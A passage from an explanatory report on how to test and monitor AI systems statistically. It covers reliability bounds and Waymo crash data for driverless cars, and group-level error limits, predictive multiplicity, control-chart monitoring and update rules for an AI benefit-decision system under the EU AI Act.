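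High prior confidence is hard to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90 per cent confidence. However, somebody would first have to show that each of the eight products met the goal of 10⁻⁸, which would take about 300 million failure-free hours per product.

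The test hours may also be weaker evidence than they seem if the car drives the same route every morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that doubt about whether tests are independent can eventually undermine the confidence gained from failure-free runs.

### Counting minor events

Minor crashes are common enough to measure quickly. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If that ratio also held for automated cars, a manufacturer could estimate the death rate from the crash rate.

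The ratio of fatal crashes to all crashes may not hold for automated cars, because software can prevent one kind of crash much better than another. Suppose automated cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, or 38 per 100 million miles, but 1 in 30 of those crashes is fatal. The automated cars would cause about 1.27 deaths per 100 million miles, more than human drivers do.

Near misses and hard braking are even more frequent, but their link with deaths is weaker. A developer who rewards the software for braking gently may also teach it to brake too late. A manufacturer should therefore measure how well minor events predict serious harm in automated cars. This requires some data on serious harm.

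### Simulating rare situations

A developer can simulate a rare situation far more often than it occurs on the road, then multiply the failure rate by the situation's real frequency. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in 10,000 hours of driving. If the car hits the child in 50 of 100,000 simulated variations, or 1 in 2,000, this situation contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. Observing 50 such collisions in ordinary driving would take about a billion hours.

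This method counts simulated failures directly instead of extrapolating from a bell curve as RoMA does, but it requires a realistic simulator and accurate frequencies for each situation. If children actually ran out once in 3,000 hours, the failure rate would be more than three times as high. Any situation the developer didn't think of has a weight of zero, no matter how many simulations are run.

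Waymo, a driverless taxi operator, has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and avoided 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about dangers that human drivers create or fail to avoid, but it cannot reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause, because all the cases come from human driving.

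### Releasing in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason to keep the car off the road. A regulator can limit the danger by allowing a small fleet first and a larger one only after the first has driven safely.

Suppose a fleet has driven a million hours without a death, and the regulator wants at most a 10 per cent chance of a death in each further stage. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, each stage can add only a ninth of the hours already driven, so the fleet would need 33 stages to pass 30 million hours. The regulator could tighten the limit as evidence accumulates, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour after a million hours to 3 × 10⁻⁷ after 10 million and 10⁻⁷ after 30 million.

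But the risks of the stages add up. By the same formula, the fleet has only a 1 in 30 chance of reaching 30 million hours without a death. Better prior evidence would improve those odds. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called "confidence bootstrapping", which uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how fast the release should proceed. Staged release also exposes pedestrians and other drivers, without their consent, to a car whose safety is still uncertain.

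### What driverless-car data can now show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Its published rates imply the following numbers of crashes, compared with those expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
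| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

Waymo has easily driven far enough to test the rate of serious injuries and deaths combined. It had three such crashes where human drivers would be expected to have 58, which implies a reduction of at least 85 per cent even allowing for chance. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no such crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so the difference could easily be luck.

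Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. A car that was 80 per cent safer would need to drive about 580 million miles, just over twice that distance, to have a good chance of showing that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 11 billion miles because they assume an improvement of only 20 per cent.

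Waymo's total mileage is too small to show that its cars meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At an average of 25 miles per hour, it amounts to about 10.9 million hours. Even with no deaths, that would support an upper bound no lower than 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, is broadly consistent with Waymo's figures. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, and that the overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of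 human drivers, although the sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the study covered about 50 million driverless miles but no freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbag deployments don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, and deployments have fallen by about as much as injuries.

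Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, and because they combine many software versions, they describe the fleet's past performance better than that of its latest update. The comparison is with all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it cannot show whether the cars match a "competent and careful" driver, the standard in the new UN rules. Waymo has compared its software with a model of an attentive, sober driver in simulated conflicts, but it cannot calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

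### Combining the evidence in a safety case

Waymo says it uses a safety case, not its crash data, to decide before release whether a new version is safe enough. The crash data later serve as a check on that decision. In a safety case for a limit of 10⁻⁷, a manufacturer could use component data for hardware failures, simulation for known hazards, and staged release for situations it did not foresee. It would also have to explain why these three sources of evidence together cover the whole risk.

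A conclusion that combines several pieces of evidence can still be weak. If a safety case depends on five claims and the assessor has 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a successful development record and a long failure-free test justify more confidence together than either does alone, but not dramatically more.

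They also recommend estimating how often each assumption fails. Suppose a car meets the limit whenever its sensors are free of ice, but the sensors ice over undetected for one hour in every 100,000. If the assessor cautiously assumes that every such hour ends in a death, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, 100 times the limit. A heater or an ice detector would lower that rate, but more simulation with clean sensors would not.

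### Whether an untestable number is useful

Littlewood and Strigini argue that very low limits are meaningful even when nobody can test them. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a critical system implies about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That limit is hardly excessive, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

A strict limit can also change a design. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed a shutdown system that failed at most once in 10 million demands, a separate mechanism had to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly argue for designing systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can measure.

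The objection is that people may mistake a target for a result. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines that set no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not give enough confidence in the figures. The guidelines instead prescribe good development practice, which Littlewood and Strigini consider far too weak as evidence of such low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* finds a similar tension in IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

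Butler and Finelli saw only two options, accepting a less strict requirement or giving up on proving it by experiment, and they liked neither. A certifier can at least keep the target separate from the evidence by printing both on the certificate. For a fleet with 10.9 million hours and no deaths, the certificate would give a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a tested upper bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, and engineering arguments would have to justify the gap, a factor of almost three. If the limit were 10⁻⁹, the gap would be a factor of nearly 300.

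## Keeping the limit valid across groups and over time

Suppose a large test shows that the benefit system wrongly refuses 0.4 per cent of eligible applicants, which is below the limit of 0.5 per cent. Recent immigrants make up 5 per cent of eligible applicants, and the system wrongly refuses 4 per cent of them. For everyone else the rate is about 0.2 per cent:

(0.05 × 4%) + (0.95 × 0.21%) ≈ 0.4%

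The system would wrongly refuse 360 of the 90,000 eligible applicants each year, or 0.4 per cent. Half of those, 180 people, would come from a group of only 4,500, so the error rate for that group would be 4 per cent. Testing more applicants from the whole population would only confirm the overall rate, so the provider has to test the group separately.

### The sample each group needs

The exact bound applies to each group as it does to the whole population, so a limit of 0.5 per cent requires 598 error-free cases from each group. A random sample of 598 eligible applicants would include only about 30 recent immigrants. Even with a 4 per cent error rate for this group, the system would get all 30 right about 29 per cent of the time, and the upper bound on its error rate for them would still be 9.5 per cent.

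| Share of eligible applicants | Eligible members a year | Random sample needed to include about 598 of them | Lowest bound from a full year's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 11,960 | 0.07% |
| 1% | 900 | 59,800 | 0.33% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 119,600 | 0.66% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 598,000 | 3.3% |

The provider can avoid the huge random samples by drawing 598 files from each group, as long as it weights the results by each group's real share of cases when it calculates the overall rate. But a good system often fails the 598-case test, and the larger plan that makes such failures less likely needs 5,096 cases, more than the number of eligible recent immigrants who apply in a year.

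Checking combinations of characteristics requires much more data. Two sexes, five age bands, six ethnic groups and disability status make 120 combinations, which would need 71,760 error-free cases, 598 for each. Many combinations also include very few applicants. If 5 per cent of applicants belong to an ethnic group, 10 per cent are disabled, 10 per cent are over 60 and half are women, and these characteristics are unrelated, about 22 eligible applicants a year have all four. Collecting 598 would take more than 26 years.

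A statistical model can estimate the error rate for a small group by also using data from similar groups. The estimate then relies partly on the assumption that the group resembles the others, which the test was meant to check.

The provider also needs to know who belongs to each group, but a benefit file might not record ethnic origin. The AI Act allows providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict safeguards.

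### One limit, a capped gap or a published table

The authority can apply the same limit to every group, cap the difference between groups, or only require the provider to report each group's error rate. The Act's documentation rules require accuracy figures for groups but set no limit on the differences between them.

Applying the 0.5 per cent limit to every group gives each applicant the same protection. But a small group can fail the test just because it has too few cases.

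A cap on the difference between groups needs an overall limit as well, because a provider could otherwise narrow the gap by treating the better-served group worse. Even with both limits, one group's error rate can be well above the overall limit. With an overall limit of 0.5 per cent and a permitted gap of one percentage point, the system could wrongly refuse 1.45 per cent of recent immigrants and 0.45 per cent of everyone else.

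The best-known American benchmark compares groups by ratio. Under guidelines dating from 1978, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants, a rate below 40 per cent for women would generally count as such evidence.

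The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agency may consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. A benefits authority could do the same by pooling results from several years or towns.

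The ratio would be a poor limit for the benefit system. Among eligible applicants, the system grants the benefit to 96 per cent of recent immigrants and 99.8 per cent of others, a ratio of 0.96. The system would easily pass, and would continue to pass until it wrongly refused about 20 per cent of recent immigrants. A ratio of selection rates suits jobs that many people fail to get, but it is insensitive to errors that are rare for most people and common for a few.

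The guidelines that contain the rule may also soon be rescinded. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to engage in racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final decision to rescind the guidelines would come in November and take effect in January 2027. The agency had apparently not issued the decision by early December.

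Employers would still face some legal risk. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately affects a protected group, will outlast the guidelines. A statute establishes this liability, and an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind the courts.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows employers to use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. The city's rules took effect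 on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a page from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces them. The rules define the calculation themselves, so it does not depend on the federal guidelines remaining in force.

The city's own worked example shows that a ratio for a small group can be unreliable. The tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which is 0.789 times the rate for white men, the most selected group, and just under four-fifths. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, it would choose seven or fewer of the 17 women about a quarter of the time by chance. The example also leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity, about 9 per cent of everyone the tool assessed.

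Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, although they must explain why and still publish its size and selection rate. A percentage is the wrong test, and a minimum number of cases would work better. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four people is too large to leave out. In the benefit data, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,700, even though it is big enough for a useful bound.

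Reporting also depends on someone checking the reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

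For the benefit system, the most defensible rule is probably to apply the 0.5 per cent limit to every group with enough cases to test, and to publish the error count and upper bound for groups that are too small. Caseworkers could decide all refusals in these smaller groups themselves with little extra work. But if a group is defined by ethnic origin, the authority would need a legal basis for handling its applications differently.

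### When equally accurate models disagree about a person

Even a system that meets its limit for every group may treat a particular person arbitrarily. Suppose two versions of the benefit system each wrongly refuse 360 eligible people a year, with no one refused by both. For those 720 people, the decision depends on which version the provider happened to release. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find such people.

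"Predictive multiplicity" means that many models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. To measure it, a developer trains a set of alternative models and keeps those whose accuracy is within a chosen distance, ε, of the best one. For each person, the conflict ratio is:

c = min(models that predict yes, models that predict no) / all models in the set

The conflict ratio runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 90 of 200 models would refuse an applicant, the ratio is 0.45. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ.

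The choice of models strongly affects the result. In an experiment on artificial data, Frohnapfel and colleagues built a region where either answer was equally likely to be right, so the models should split evenly there. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data, the models behaved alike in that region and the test missed much of the conflict. With only 200 models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, the test found most of it. An experiment with 253 models that predicted employment from US census survey data also found more conflict when the training data varied.

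The researchers then compared this shortcut with an algorithm that finds every sufficiently accurate model of one simple type. On COMPAS, a data set used to predict reoffending, the full set contained more than 2 million models. For 52 per cent of the people, at least one model disagreed with the others. The shortcut found 48 per cent with 500 models. These shares look alarming because a single disagreeing model is enough to count a person. The conflict ratio is more informative because it shows how many models disagree.

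"Similar accuracy" was also a loose standard in the artificial and census experiments. The best census model was 77.6 per cent accurate, and ε, the permitted shortfall from the best model, was ten percentage points, so a model that was 67.6 per cent accurate counted as similar. For a benefit system with a limit of 0.5 per cent on wrongful refusals, the authority would need to set a much smaller ε and apply it to both kinds of error.

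Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on the Act's references to accuracy for "specific persons", which they read as requiring information about performance for individuals. They suggest that providers supply a tool that calculates a conflict ratio for every applicant. Deployers would send applicants with high ratios to a human, which they acknowledge goes beyond deployers' current duties. Their reading is open to dispute because the Act does not explain how to choose the persons, and the phrase might refer only to the group figures in the technical documentation.

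The tool would be useful whatever the Act requires, because it doesn't need known correct answers and works on live applications from groups too small to test. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are correct. If all 200 models learn the same mistake from caseworkers' past decisions, the conflict ratio will be zero.

### Turning the limit into an alarm

A test covers the system and its applicants at one moment. The amended *Article 72* of the AI Act requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life, so that the provider can check whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation and can include the robustness rechecks described earlier. The Commission must issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III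 systems begin.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, turns the limit into a monthly alarm. The provider plots a count of errors each month and investigates when it is too high to be plausible as chance. Suppose the provider has corrected the fault that affected recent immigrants, and the system now wrongly refuses 0.25 per cent of eligible applicants in every group. The chart could work as follows:

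1. **Collect the counts.** Each month, experienced caseworkers decide again a random fifth of the applications the system refused, about 154 files. All wrongful refusals are among the refused files, so this sample covers a fifth of the month's 7,500 eligible applicants, or 1,500 people.
2. **Find the normal count.** At 0.25 per cent, the caseworkers should find 3.75 wrongful refusals a month on average.
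3. **Set the alarm.** Charts of this kind usually place it three standard deviations above the average. For rare, independent errors the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so the line is 3.75 + 3 × √3.75 = 9.6. Ten or more wrongful refusals trigger the alarm.
4. **Check the delay.** The provider calculates how long the alarm would take at different error rates.

| True rate of wrongful refusals | Average count | Chance of an alarm in a month | Average wait for an alarm |
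|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3.75 | 0.5% | 16 years |
| 0.5% | 7.5 | 22% | 4.5 months |
| 0.75% | 11.25 | 69% | 1.5 months |
| 1% | 15 | 93% | 1.1 months |

The first row shows how rare false alarms would be. The second shows the drawback, which is that a system that had deteriorated to the limit would have about a 5 per cent chance of running for a year without an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold or checking more files would shorten the delay in detecting such a system.

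A cumulative chart can detect a small, lasting rise sooner because it combines results from several months. Each month, the provider adds the error count minus 5.4, a value between the average monthly counts at error rates of 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. Starting from zero, monthly counts of 7, 8, 7 and 9 would not trigger the ordinary alarm, but they would bring the total to 9.4. With an alarm level of 7, the provider would start investigating in the fourth month.

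An overall chart can also miss a failing group. If wrongful refusals of recent immigrants rose again to 4 per cent, the average overall count would rise only to about 6.6, and the alarm would take almost eight months on average to sound. In a separate chart for this group, the normal count is 0.19 a month. An alarm set at a count of three would sound in less than two months on average after the same rise, and 20 such charts would together give a false alarm only about once in four years. Monitoring can therefore catch a large deterioration in a group too small to test strictly before release.

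The authority should decide in advance what happens after an alarm. It could send all recommended refusals to caseworkers until the provider finds the cause. The provider must take corrective action immediately if it has reason to think the system no longer complies with the Act.

### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

The chart works because caseworkers can decide an old application again from its file. Counting successful appeals would be much cheaper, but the count could stay flat while errors doubled. At a rate of 0.25 per cent, the system wrongly refuses about 19 people a month. If a third of them appeal and win, the count is about six. If the number wrongly refused doubles to 38 but a confusing new letter halves the share who appeal, the count is still about six.

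Appeals also take time. If half of successful appeals take longer than six months, recent months will look better than older ones. The provider can correct for this by counting only appeals that succeed within a fixed period after each refusal. If that period is six months, the alarm will come at least six months late.

In many other applications, such as bank lending, outcomes exist only for people the system approved. A chart based on loan defaults would therefore detect wrongful approvals but miss wrongful refusals. Retraining on the same records can make this worse, because they contain no evidence that could correct them.

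A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse and see how many repay. If it made 1,000 such loans of €2,000 each and 20 per cent of the borrowers defaulted, it would have lent €400,000 to people who defaulted, and some of them would be left with debts they cannot pay. A hospital could more easily justify re-examining a random sample of the patients its software cleared.

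Changes in the inputs, the share of refusals, and the average conflict ratio appear immediately. These changes do not measure errors, so they are useful mainly for deciding when to check more files.

### When an update requires a new assessment

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Extending the benefit system to emergency housing would alter its purpose. Retraining it on a new year's files would be a substantial modification if the provider had not planned the retraining and it raised wrongful refusals to 0.6 per cent. Changing the on-screen font would normally not be a substantial modification.

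When an unplanned change does not alter the system's purpose, the provider has to determine whether it affects compliance, and often only a test can show that. In practice, the provider should therefore repeat the acceptance test after every unplanned change to the model, the decision thresholds or the way the system reads documents. Because the provider carries out its own assessment of the benefit system, no outsider has to confirm its conclusion that a change was minor. Certificates issued by a notified body under the Act also expire, after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in products.

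Frohnapfel and colleagues note that a deployer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties. The authority could therefore become responsible for the error limit and the technical documentation if it retrained the system on local files without telling the supplier.

The applicants can also change while the system stays the same. In a recession, many people with unusual work histories might apply for the first time, and wrongful refusals could rise above the limit. No new assessment would be due without a modification to the system, so only monitoring would reveal the problem.

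American medical device law has a more developed procedure for planned updates. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, their risks, the data and tests it will use for each, and the acceptance criteria the updated device must meet. It can then release an update without asking the FDA again if the update follows the plan and meets the criteria, but it should not release one that fails them.

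The AI Act allows something similar, since a change that the provider planned in the original assessment is not a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, the provider must describe the planned changes in the technical documentation. A plan for the benefit system could allow retraining on new files if the new version wrongly refuses no more than 17 of 5,096 fresh cases and passes the test for each large group.

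Frequent updates would make this plan hard to follow. Twelve updates a year would require more than 61,000 fresh cases, about two-thirds of all eligible applicants. The risk of a false pass also grows with each update, as it does when a provider keeps retesting one system, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require stronger evidence from each.

### When someone else changes the model

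Many providers build on a general-purpose model that another company runs and updates. If the benefit system uses such a model to read payslips and the supplier replaces the model, the provider's existing test results describe the old system, even though the provider has changed nothing.

The Act's definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change, so the replacement could count as one if it affects compliance. Any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. Read literally, this might include the model supplier, but that would be strange if the supplier did not know that anyone used its model to assess benefits. It is safer to assume that the benefit system's provider remains responsible. The Act requires that provider to have a written agreement with the supplier covering the information and technical access it needs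 to comply.

That agreement should let the provider stay on a fixed version of the model and give it enough notice to test a replacement. A provider that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids unannounced changes but has to handle its own maintenance.

The provider can also run 299 stored applications through the system every night. If a new model changed the recommendation in 1 per cent of cases, the nightly check would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Some recommendations may vary from run to run even without a new model, so the provider first needs to know how much variation is normal. The check can detect a change, but the provider has to repeat the full test to find out whether the new version still meets the limit. It can reuse its labelled cases if it has kept them secret from the model supplier and from its own developers.
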